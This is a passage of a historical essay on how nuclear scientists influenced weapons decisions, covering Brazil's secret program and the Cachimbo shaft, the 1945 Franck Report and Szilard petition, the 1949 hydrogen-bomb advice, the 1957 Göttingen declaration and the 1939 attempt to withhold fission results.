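Rex Nazaré Alves ran CNEN from 1982 to 1990. He paid for much of the work through secret bank accounts that the National Security Council funded, and newspapers later printed cheques he had signed. He told interviewers that the research groups did not communicate with one another, so that a leak from one would reveal little about the rest.

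The navy's project was the only one to succeed. Othon Pinheiro da Silva, the naval officer in charge, based it at IPEN, a nuclear research institute on the University of São Paulo's campus. His team first enriched uranium in centrifuges in 1982. The navy then built a larger plant at Aramar, outside the town of Iperó. Officers there wore civilian clothes and let local people believe they were building a machinery factory. President José Sarney announced the achievement in September 1987, when the navy was enriching uranium to about 2%.

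Uranium enriched to 2% is useless for a bomb, and Cirincione reports that neither navy plant is thought to have made weapons-grade material. The submarine also gave the navy a military reason other than a bomb to enrich uranium. But Goldemberg visited Aramar and concluded that the navy could expand the plant to reach weapons grade.

Solimões is much harder to explain as anything but preparation for an explosion. The aims in Venturini's memorandum included nuclear explosives, though these were described as peaceful. The air force also had a shaft about 300 metres deep, where a bomb could be tested, at its base near Cachimbo in the Amazon. But the program did not yet have the material for a bomb. The air force's lasers never produced a useful amount of enriched uranium, and the army's reactor was still at a very early stage in 1990.

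A congressional inquiry concluded in 1990 that the government had at some point decided to build a nuclear device through Solimões. Cirincione finds that the government and the armed forces had agreed only to acquire the option of building weapons, and describes the officers who wanted a bomb as a narrow faction. In 1986, American intelligence analysts saw no political decision to build weapons, according to the Wilson Center. In 1985, however, they had worried about the CNEN president's "reputation of favoring a nuclear option", according to another Wilson Center summary.

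These conclusions differ less than they seem to, because a government can decide to develop one explosive device without deciding to build an arsenal. India had done so in 1974. On the available evidence, Brazil went further towards a bomb than Argentina did, since it had both a written plan for an explosive and a place to test it. But most of what Brazil achieved was in enrichment, which it wanted for several other reasons.

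### The scientists who did the work

The navy had no large laboratories of its own and had used university physicists since the Second World War, when they built sonar equipment for it. Pinheiro da Silva went to IPEN because its researchers already knew how to prepare the uranium compounds he needed. They had also worked out how to make the uranium hexafluoride that Germany could not supply.

Goldemberg said that the university did not resist this work, because people there considered enrichment a good thing and did not think it was for weapons. Physicists had been asking for Brazilian technology for years, and the navy was paying for it. Separating the research groups made it easier to join, because a chemist preparing uranium gas did not need to know what the air force was planning. Ennio Candotti, a physicist and leading member of the SBPC, told the 1990 inquiry that some scientists might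 have worked for a military program without knowing it.

Others may have been attracted by the bomb itself. Burr (2017), in *Nuclear Intelligence via Three Martinis*, suggests that prestige alone might have motivated some scientists, though he thinks politicians would have needed a stronger reason. Goldemberg and another leading critic, the physicist Luiz Pinguelli Rosa, assured Chaves that the whole scientific community had opposed building nuclear weapons. Yet Goldemberg told interviewers in 2010 that he was certain one eminent colleague, José Leite Lopes, had wanted to make a bomb and saw himself as Brazil's Bhabha. This is only Goldemberg's impression of Leite Lopes, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that the opposition was unanimous.

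Goldemberg gave himself and the state government some credit for keeping weapons work out of IPEN. The governor of São Paulo, André Franco Montoro, opposed the military government, and Goldemberg had once written his speeches. When officers asked Montoro to let the federal government take over the institute, he consulted Goldemberg, and the state kept the right to appoint the institute's head. This seems to have been a weak safeguard, since CNEN already supervised the institute, and in 1986 the navy fenced off part of it and ran that part itself.

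### How physicists exposed the Cachimbo shaft

Opposing the program carried some risk. In June 1980 the press obtained a document from the security office of the Ministry of Mines and Energy that accused scientists, politicians, businessmen and journalists of conspiring against Brazil's nuclear industry. Goldemberg and Pinguelli Rosa were among the accused. The minister did not retract the accusations and said only that he was sorry about the leak.

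The critics had little evidence at first. In 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, Israeli officials revealed that Brazil had been sending uranium to Iraq. The SBPC set up a committee to look for military work in Brazil, and it found no sign of any. At about the same time, Venturini invited Goldemberg to a private meeting, which some colleagues thought improper. Venturini told the 1990 inquiry that he had wanted scientific advice and that Goldemberg, after consulting his colleagues, had said they did not wish to comment. If this is true, the scientists gave up a chance to influence the program from inside, but Venturini had an obvious interest in giving that account.

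By 1982 the Physical Society had noticed research agreements between IPEN and the air force's technical centre. It objected to secret work in universities and warned that separate "blocks" of research could lead to a bomb once combined. It had correctly guessed how Alves organized the program. The centre's director insisted that the work was civilian. In 1984 Pinguelli Rosa and other physicists said publicly that the armed forces were working towards a bomb, though Goldemberg remained more cautious.

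The strongest evidence came from a geologist, Arno Bertoldo. He learned that a state mining company was drilling at Cachimbo, where there were no minerals of interest, and that its employees did not know why they were drilling. He told Pinguelli Rosa, who advised him to go to the press so that the government would have to respond. The newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* published the story on 8 August 1986.

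Officials gave conflicting explanations, including that the site was for nuclear waste. A Physical Society committee, with Pinguelli Rosa as its rapporteur, found that neither the shape of the shafts nor the surrounding rock suited waste, and that the shafts closely resembled those the United States used for nuclear tests in Nevada. Using data from the American Project Plowshare, Pinguelli Rosa calculated that one shaft could contain an explosion about as large as the Hiroshima bomb's. The committee also concluded that Brazil did not yet have enough fissile material for a bomb. The SBPC set up a second committee, which was more careful and called the conditions at Cachimbo necessary but not sufficient for a weapon test.

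Sarney, Brazil's first civilian president in 21 years, later told an interviewer that the program had surprised him too, and that the National Security Council informed him about Cachimbo a year after he took office (MercoPress, 2005). He took office in March 1985, so he probably knew about the shafts some months before the newspaper's readers did.

The physicists had made the official explanation very hard to believe, but they had not stopped the program. Sarney kept it secret for another year and then presented its enrichment work as a national triumph. Even some of his critics welcomed the announcement. The most reassuring point in the Physical Society's report had been that Brazil lacked the material for a bomb, but the country now had a plant that could eventually make it.

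### The constitution and Collor's shovel

Brazil was writing a new constitution at the time. Goldemberg presented the assembly with an SBPC proposal, signed by 62,000 people, to ban the manufacture, storage and transport of nuclear weapons. In 1988 the assembly adopted a less explicit clause, which allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes and with the approval of Congress.

Goldemberg praised this wording because it required Congress's approval, which his own proposal had not. CNEN's leaders also liked it, because they could still argue that a nuclear explosion was peaceful. Fábio Feldmann, an environmentalist deputy, tried to ban both nuclear weapons and power stations. He won 38 to 5 in one committee but lost in the next. The assembly also voted 253 to 87 against closing Aramar. Some left-wing parties joined the right in defending the plant because they saw it as protection against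 American interference.

Chaves regards these votes as tacit approval of the parallel program. In the short run he is right, since nothing in the clause forced the navy or the air force to stop. But the clause required Congress's approval, and in April 1990 a deputy, Anna Maria Rattes, asked for an inquiry on the ground that the program was operating without it. Congress agreed, and Venturini, Alves and Pinheiro da Silva had to testify, with Pinguelli Rosa assisting as a technical adviser.

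Fernando Collor, who had just become the first president in thirty years to win office by popular vote, replaced Alves at CNEN with an opponent of the parallel program and appointed Goldemberg secretary of science and technology. Collor told Goldemberg that he opposed nuclear weapons. Collor's father, a senator, had once watched an American nuclear test in the Pacific. When Collor then asked for Goldemberg's opinion, Goldemberg said the weapons would make Brazil less safe, because Argentina would build them too.

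Collor then ordered the armed forces to let Goldemberg inspect all their nuclear installations, which Goldemberg had doubted they would allow. On 17 September 1990 Collor flew to Cachimbo with Goldemberg and the military leaders and threw lime into the shaft. A week later he told the United Nations that Brazil was giving up even peaceful nuclear explosions. One of Sarney's generals later claimed that Sarney had already sealed the shafts and that Collor had them reopened for the ceremony. Even if that is true, Collor's UN speech ended the ambiguity that CNEN had defended in the constitution two years earlier.

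When Goldemberg was asked in 2010 why Brazil never built a bomb, he first cited opposition from scientists, civil society and Montoro's party. Later in the same interview, he said the people running the program had tried but were not competent enough, because the military government had driven out the best scientists. The second explanation better fits the state of the air force and army projects. The physicists' opposition mattered more to how the program ended than to its failure to produce a bomb. Collor would probably have closed the Cachimbo shaft without their advice, but they had already made it a public scandal, and Goldemberg, a physicist, could check what the officers told Collor.

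### From joint declarations to mutual inspection

In November 1983 the Brazilian Physical Society and its Argentine counterpart jointly called for civilian control of nuclear technology and rejected an arms race between their countries. A year later Fernando de Souza Barros and Luis Masperi signed a second statement for the societies, which called it immoral for physicists to work on projects that could lead to an arms race. From then on, the societies issued a yearly declaration supporting mutual controls. In 1985 Pinguelli Rosa took the idea to Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, and proposed a treaty between the two countries.

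The atomic agencies were already in contact. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* lists exchanges of experts and joint research among the terms of the 1980 agreement. In October 1983 Alves toured Argentine nuclear plants at the invitation of Castro Madero, who was then running a secret enrichment program of his own. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the two countries' nuclear experts were first united by their opposition to the international non-proliferation rules. The experts wanted to help each other resist foreign inspectors, while the physicists' societies wanted both programs inspected.

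Sarney and Alfonsín met in November 1985 and set up a joint working group on nuclear policy, which became a permanent committee in 1988. Most of its members were officials and scientists, including staff from CNEN and the CNEA. Alfonsín showed Sarney Argentina's secret plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Sarney showed him Brazil's at Aramar in 1988. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* credits the two men with choosing to trust each other after the discovery at Cachimbo rather than competing harder.

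In 1991 Collor and Carlos Menem, Alfonsín's successor, formalized the visits by creating ABACC, a joint agency that keeps accounts of both countries' nuclear material and inspects their plants, so that each can check on the other. Goldemberg recalled that the two presidents chose this arrangement over the NPT partly because many Brazilians suspected the IAEA's inspectors of working for the CIA. By 1994 Brazil had also accepted IAEA inspection of its whole program, and it joined the NPT in 1998.

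Historians disagree about what made this possible. Freire Junior, Hurtado and colleagues (2015) credit the end of the dictatorships and the building of democratic institutions. Chaves cites research by Rodrigo Mallea that traces it to earlier diplomacy. In 1979 Brazil and Argentina settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River, and in 1982 Brazil supported Argentina politically during the Falklands War. *Un arduo camino a la cooperación* (2025) considers several causes together, including the type of government, regional rivalry and US influence. Paulo Wrobel and John Redick, who studied the scientists' role, called it modest but important.

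The order of events supports Mallea on cooperation, since the generals signed the 1980 agreement before either country had an elected government. It also supports the case that democracy mattered for inspection, because the military governments hid enrichment plants from each other during years of cooperation, and only civilian presidents opened them. The physicists had asked for mutual controls before any president adopted the idea, and their annual declarations showed politicians that experts in both countries would support it. If the physicists had said nothing, the agencies would still have exchanged visits and technology, but they would have had less reason to accept inspectors, since they had come together partly to avoid inspection.

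The navy kept its centrifuges. In 1993 Pinheiro da Silva said Aramar would not enrich uranium above 20% "because of a political decision". In 2004 Brazil's state fuel company began building an industrial enrichment plant that would use the navy's centrifuges. Most of the physicists who fought the parallel program had never objected to the centrifuge work.

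## What nuclear scientists achieved by advising and protesting against weapons

Brazil's physicists could take what they knew to a newspaper and later to Congress. In 1945 the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs, could not legally do either, so they sent reports and petitions to officials who were free to ignore them. In 1949 a committee of eminent scientists advised the US government against building a hydrogen bomb, through a channel the US Congress had created. In 1957 eighteen West German physicists went straight to the press. All three groups failed to get the decision they wanted, though for different reasons. The scientists of 1945 had more influence on American institutions after the war than on the bombing of Japan.

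### The Franck Report's case against a surprise attack

The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory designed reactors for the Manhattan Project. By 1944 it had solved most of its main problems, and its staff had time to discuss what the bomb would mean after the war. Many had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered in May 1945 without one.

That month Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee of officials and science administrators to advise on the bomb. Its scientific panel consisted of four physicists: J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos; Enrico Fermi; Ernest Lawrence; and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. Compton briefed his staff on 2 June, which set off "a flurry of activity", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Nine days later, seven staff members had a report ready.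 James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, chaired the group, which included the chemist Glenn Seaborg and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had drafted Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Physicists elsewhere knew the basic science, and Russia almost certainly had uranium. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The forecast was good, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. The report also argued that a larger American arsenal would give little protection, because an enemy could destroy the main American cities in a single surprise attack. It concluded that safety depended on an international agreement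 with real inspections, and that mistrust was the obstacle to one.

How the United States first revealed the bomb would affect that mistrust. A country that built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning would struggle to convince others that it wanted the weapon abolished. Franck's group proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The United States could still use it against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001) stresses this condition because officials at the time and several historians since have described the report as opposing any use at all.

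The group also argued that if an agreement looked unlikely, the United States should delay revealing that the bomb worked, even if that meant having no demonstration, and build up a stockpile in the meantime. It expected an arms race to begin as soon as other countries found out. This part of the argument is weaker because it assumed that other countries were waiting for proof. Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943, with help from spies at Los Alamos. The group also admitted that delay could backfire if the American public would not pay for more research without seeing a result.

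Stimson's scientific panel came to the opposite conclusion on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It did recommend telling Russia, France and China about the bomb beforehand, and it said that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

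The two groups disagreed very little about physics. The panel gave most weight to ending the war and saving American lives, while Franck's group was thinking about the next ten years and doubted that the first bombs would make Japan surrender. Neither priority was a technical finding, as the panel more or less conceded. But the government now had the advice it wanted, signed by the most senior scientists in the project.

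### The petition and the poll

In July Szilard tried to reach President Truman directly with a petition. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Szilard then rewrote it to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

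Seventy people signed Szilard's petition, including Szilard himself. Kirstein found published counts ranging from about 60 to 155, partly because the signatures were spread across nine copies. The signers included Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics, but also biologists, research assistants and many junior chemists.

Compton told Washington that Szilard had first asked that the bomb not be used in the war at all, and had weakened the petition because his colleagues would not sign the original. Kirstein replies that the two versions were nearly the same, since the first already said the United States might have to reconsider if Japan rejected its terms. He is right that Szilard never ruled out using the bomb, but the first version ended by asking Truman to hold off for the time being, while the second ended by saying when he could go ahead.

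The petition did less well elsewhere. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it spread quickly at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, until the army stopped it, saying it revealed that a usable bomb existed. Eighteen scientists there signed a version asking for an explicit warning about the new weapon. Two others, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counterpetition that called Szilard's a breach of security. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate Szilard's petition, telling him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in.

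Compton also had the Chicago staff polled. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes on five options.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
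| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could cite these results. In the first three rows combined, 87% of the voters accepted full military use at some point. In all the rows except the first, 85% wanted the government to try something else before full use, or never to use the bomb in that war. The most popular option, a "military demonstration", was also the vaguest. Kirstein notes that officials often used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing a city, so some people might have read it as a description of Hiroshima, while a voter could have been imagining a demonstration on an isolated naval base.

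### How far the papers travelled

Compton sent the Franck Report to Stimson's office on 12 June with his own covering memo. He wrote that postponing use of the bomb would lengthen the war and cause more deaths, and that the scientific panel would give its opinion in a few days. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, thinks Compton meant to weaken the report's effect. But the report was probably too late in any case. The Interim Committee had recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and Byers writes that historians believe Truman agreed the same day. Compton seems not to have told his staff what the committee would advise, so Franck's group wrote its report to influence a recommendation the committee had already made.

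Szilard gave Compton the signed petition in a separate envelope, so that only people authorized to open the president's mail would see the names. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves had long distrusted Szilard and had put him under surveillance. Groves kept the papers for about a week and sent them to Stimson's office on 1 August. Officials there decided that forwarding them to the White House would serve no useful purpose, and Truman never saw them. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

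Truman would probably have gone ahead even if he had read the petition. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China had published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and the Japanese government had dismissed them. An official could have argued that this met the petition's main condition, which was that Japan refuse public terms. Szilard could have objected that the terms were too vague, since they did not say what would happen to the emperor.

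After the war, security officers drew up lists of the petition's signers and classed each as "important" or "not important". Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. According to the museum's history, few signers continued in weapons work, because many could not get clearance and others no longer wanted to.

### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

By 1949 scientists had an official way to advise on nuclear weapons. The law that created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also gave it a General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. After the Soviet test that August, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "super", a hydrogen bomb that would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion.

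Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight opposed an all-out effort to develop a hydrogen bomb. The committee thought a determined program had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It believed that only the carrying capacity of a plane or ship would limit the bomb's power, because the builders could keep adding cheap fuel. It expected bombs hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and argued that such a weapon would inevitably kill civilians on a vast scale. It was also unsure whether a hydrogen bomb would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs.

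Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, argued in a majority annex that the United States should never produce the weapon. They thought that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from building one too, and that America's existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used one. They also thought that by holding back, the United States might set an example of limits on war. In a minority annex, Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a more conditional policy. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

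According to some later accounts, the committee opposed only a crash program. At the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance, Oppenheimer said the majority had not meant its opposition to be permanent and unqualified. But when a lawyer read him the sentence about never producing the bomb, he admitted that it "opposed the program", as quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they urged the commission to study ways of making more fissile material and to intensify work on battlefield atomic weapons.

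The AEC's five members were divided too. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) presented their views to Truman that November. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the bomb provided the Defense Department agreed. Dean warned that publicly renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly and alarm America's allies. Smyth pointed out that Truman could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

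Supporters of the bomb had been lobbying for it since the Soviet test. Teller, who had been working on the idea since the war, pushed for a large program. Lawrence travelled to Washington to press for it, and Strauss urged it on his fellow commissioners and then on Truman. In a memorandum to Truman, Lilienthal described several scientists as "missionaries for the project" and said that members of Congress had come back enthusiastic from visits to Los Alamos and Berkeley, where Lawrence had his laboratory. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, was planning a special meeting on the subject.

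Truman asked Lilienthal, the secretary of state and the secretary of defense to advise him. In a meeting of about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, he asked them whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he approved work on an American one.

Teller, Lawrence and Strauss probably sped up Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, but he was under pressure from others too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the bomb, McMahon was pressing for it, and a senator had already mentioned it on television. If the three men had kept quiet, Truman would still have had to explain why he was leaving the weapon to the Soviet Union. Their support did help him in one important way, because with famous physicists on both sides, he could overrule his official scientific advisers without seeming to reject expert opinion.

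The committee's opposition did change how the government reached the decision. The commission usually settled such questions itself after consulting the Defense Department, but it considered this one serious enough to take to the president. The opponents got three months of debate at the highest level, which nobody in Chicago had got in 1945. The commissioners had warned Truman that an all-out program might struggle to win scientists' support, but enough scientists later joined for it to succeed. Fermi himself helped with the calculations at Los Alamos that summer.

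Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later decided that the committee had been basically right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he argues that the United States could have safely waited because its atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up with any Soviet advance. His argument is more convincing than the majority's hope of setting an example. Soviet physicists had been working on hydrogen bombs since 1948, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Truman might have lost little by waiting, but he probably wouldn't have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

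### Eighteen physicists in Göttingen

West Germany promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but the promise did not bar its army from using American ones. By 1956 Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor, and Franz Josef Strauß, the defence minister, wanted to equip the army with missiles and aircraft that could carry them. A group of leading physicists wrote privately to Strauß that November and met him in January, but did not get the assurances they wanted. On 5 April 1957 Adenauer told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were basically a further development of artillery.

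A week later, eighteen physicists published a reply that became known as the Göttingen declaration. They included Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who did much of the drafting. Several had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project. They explained that a single tactical weapon could do roughly as much damage to a city as the Hiroshima bomb had, and that hydrogen bombs could probably wipe out the whole West German population. They argued that a small country would protect itself best by voluntarily giving up nuclear weapons of every kind. All eighteen refused to take part in making, testing or using such weapons, but said they would gladly continue to work on nuclear energy.

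In the declaration, the scientists asked their own government for a decision and said what they themselves would refuse to do. They did not call for world disarmament. They accepted that fear of hydrogen bombs was helping to keep the peace for the time being, and they made no specific proposals to the great powers.

Adenauer at first said that the scientists lacked the knowledge to judge the matter and should have come to him beforehand. But he faced an election in September and could not easily dismiss the country's best-known scientists. He spent most of 17 April with five of them, along with Strauß and senior generals. The joint statement afterwards said that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons, so the government had no reason to ask physicists to work on them.

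This gave the physicists very little that was new, since Adenauer had made the same promise in 1954. His party then won an absolute majority in the election. In March 1958 parliament approved equipping the armed forces with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, although the warheads stayed under American control.

Historians generally credit the declaration with turning nuclear armament into a national controversy. It lent scientific authority to the large protest campaign that Social Democrats, trade unions and church groups organized in 1958, and it helped make it normal for West German scientists to speak publicly on politics. The case that it prevented a German bomb is much weaker, because West Germany's 1954 promise and its allies' opposition already made one unlikely.

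In 1957 and 1958 Strauß secretly negotiated with France and Italy about producing nuclear weapons together. The physicists' refusal to work on such weapons might have mattered more if the project had gone ahead and needed German physicists, because Strauß would have had to recruit them after the most eminent people in the field had publicly refused. De Gaulle ended France's participation in 1958, so nobody found out whether younger physicists would also have refused.

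### Whether the scientists lacked political position

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied the atomic scientists' attempts to influence American policy. They argue that expertise, fame and access to leaders were not enough, and that a person who wants to affect decisions reliably must be the one who makes them. Lerangis sets out much of the case in *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Palladium, 2021).

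In 1944 Niels Bohr, one of the most respected physicists in the world, met both Roosevelt and Churchill to urge them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin work on international control. The two leaders then secretly agreed to reject the idea and have Bohr watched. In May 1945 Leo Szilard took similar arguments to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, and suggested that scientists should advise the cabinet directly. Szilard's manner and his wish to help make policy put Byrnes off.

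Lerangis contrasts Szilard with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran America's wartime research agency. Bush had learned how Washington worked, won over the president's closest adviser and built an organization that reported to the president. In 1941 he told Lawrence, who was pressing for faster work on the bomb, to use official channels or stay outside. Szilard could collect signatures but had no organization behind him and nothing to bargain with.

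The comparison shows why Bush could get a program started. It is less useful for explaining who could have stopped the bombing of Japan, because Bush succeeded partly by leaving such decisions to politicians and generals. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, proposed in June 1945 that the United States warn Japan about the bomb, offer to let it keep its emperor and wait two or three days for an answer. He also failed to prevent the bombing, even though he had the kind of position that Szilard lacked.

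The hydrogen bomb is a harder case for the argument. The General Advisory Committee had a position created by law and the support of the AEC's chairman, and its report reached the president within weeks. Burja and Lerangis could answer, correctly, that advisers still don't decide, but Teller and Lawrence got their way without deciding either. Their message suited a president who was worried about the Soviet Union and under pressure from Congress. Bhabha and the American laboratory directors had likewise done best when a politician already had reasons to agree with them.

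In West Germany, the physicists published a declaration because private letters had failed. They forced Chancellor Adenauer to respond within a week, something Szilard never managed with Truman, because voters could read the declaration and the physicists could not be accused of revealing secrets. They still had no control over what parliament approved the next year.

The scientists' position therefore explains part of the record, because it largely determined whether a leader heard their objections. The Chicago petition never reached the president. But once a leader had heard the objections, the outcome depended more on how strongly he wanted the weapon and whether he could find other scientists to support him. The claim that only decision-makers reliably affect decisions is also nearly true by definition, so it would be more useful to know when advisers succeed.

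### What the scientists helped to build afterwards

The political scientist John Mark Hansen takes a more favourable view in *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, published in The Atlantic. He argues that the Chicago scientists' main achievements came after the war, when they could speak in public. They formed associations, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and lobbied Congress. Later scientists joined campaigns for test bans and arms control. The physicist von Hippel (2024) also writes that some scientists who tried to influence nuclear policy succeeded.

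The clearest success was civilian control of atomic energy. In late 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given the military a large part in running it. Scientists from the wartime laboratories went to Washington to oppose the bill, and an alternative that put a civilian commission in charge became law in 1946. Palladium, which is generally sceptical of Szilard's influence, agrees that this campaign worked to an extent, but notes that the law gave control to civilians, not scientists.

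The Franck Report became part of this campaign. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted it, asked the army in January 1946 to declassify it, and the *Bulletin* printed it that May, after army censors had removed several passages. Some of these passages contained no technical secrets, according to *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012). One heavily crossed-out sentence appears to warn that an unannounced attack might make other countries see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

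Scientists were in a much better position to influence policy than they had been a year earlier. Congress had not yet decided who would run atomic energy, the bomb was no longer secret, and reporters wanted to hear from the people who had built it. The scientists also had a powerful sponsor in McMahon, who wrote the civilian bill. If they had stayed out of the debate, Congress might well have passed the War Department's bill, because few other people understood the subject well enough to challenge it.

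Civilian control had limited power to restrain weapons programs. The commission it created advised against the hydrogen bomb by three votes to two, but Truman was free to overrule it. McMahon, who had been the scientists' ally in 1946, was by then one of the bomb's strongest supporters.

International control, the main aim of the Franck Report, failed. The United States proposed a plan to the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that radical proposals of this kind could win broad support, though that support was often tenuous or cynical. They also conclude that the public sphere can be an important source of influence, while secrecy may be harmful. This fits the contrast between Szilard's secret petition, which a general could withhold, and the public campaign of 1946.

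The scientists' ideas lasted longer than the plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* recounts that the political scientist Robert Gilpin traced a school of American thinking about arms control back to the Franck Report. Hansen goes further and suggests that the scientists helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945. They may have contributed by explaining to the public what the weapons do and by treating them as different from ordinary bombs. But the fear of retaliation and the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also discouraged their use, and it is impossible to say how much of the restraint would have existed without the scientists.

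## What happened when nuclear scientists refused, withheld results or left

In early 1939, before his 1945 petition, Leo Szilard tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing research that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. A petition only asks an official to change course, whereas withholding results or labour deprives a weapons program of something it needs. Governments usually respond to a refusal by finding other scientists, and the harm to the program depends largely on how long that takes.

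### How Joliot-Curie ended the first publication ban

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. If, on average, more than one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction grows. Physicists learned in January 1939 that uranium could split, but nobody knew how many neutrons came out. Szilard, an unemployed refugee in New York, wanted to keep the answer secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded with "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on participants' papers and interviews.

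On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. He warned that a bomb might be possible and promised to cable if physicists in America agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own work on fission and didn't mention secrecy. The French had good reason to think they had a competitor and that Szilard spoke only for himself. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

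Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, he asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. After the French article appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the most important number, neutrons per fission, was still unpublished.

His friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, the journals would hold them back, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a competing laboratory in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

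Joliot-Curie refused in early April, cabling that his opinion was "to publish now". Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, attributed the refusal to one American letter already in print. Weart found several reasons. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy in principle, and his team needed to be first with its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power research. An American news service had wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had already made the team's discovery. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact apparently proposed by two refugees, and they thought a bomb was many years away.

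After his refusal, Columbia also stopped withholding its results. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, somewhat above the true figure of about 2.5. The article led the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government and prompted German scientists to write two separate letters to their own.

A successful ban would have delayed the German letters, but probably not for long, because German physicists could have worked out the chain reaction themselves. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of one another once they knew about fission.

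### The graphite measurement that stayed secret

Szilard had more success in 1940. Physicists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, but Americans had not. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. He also proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The government's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

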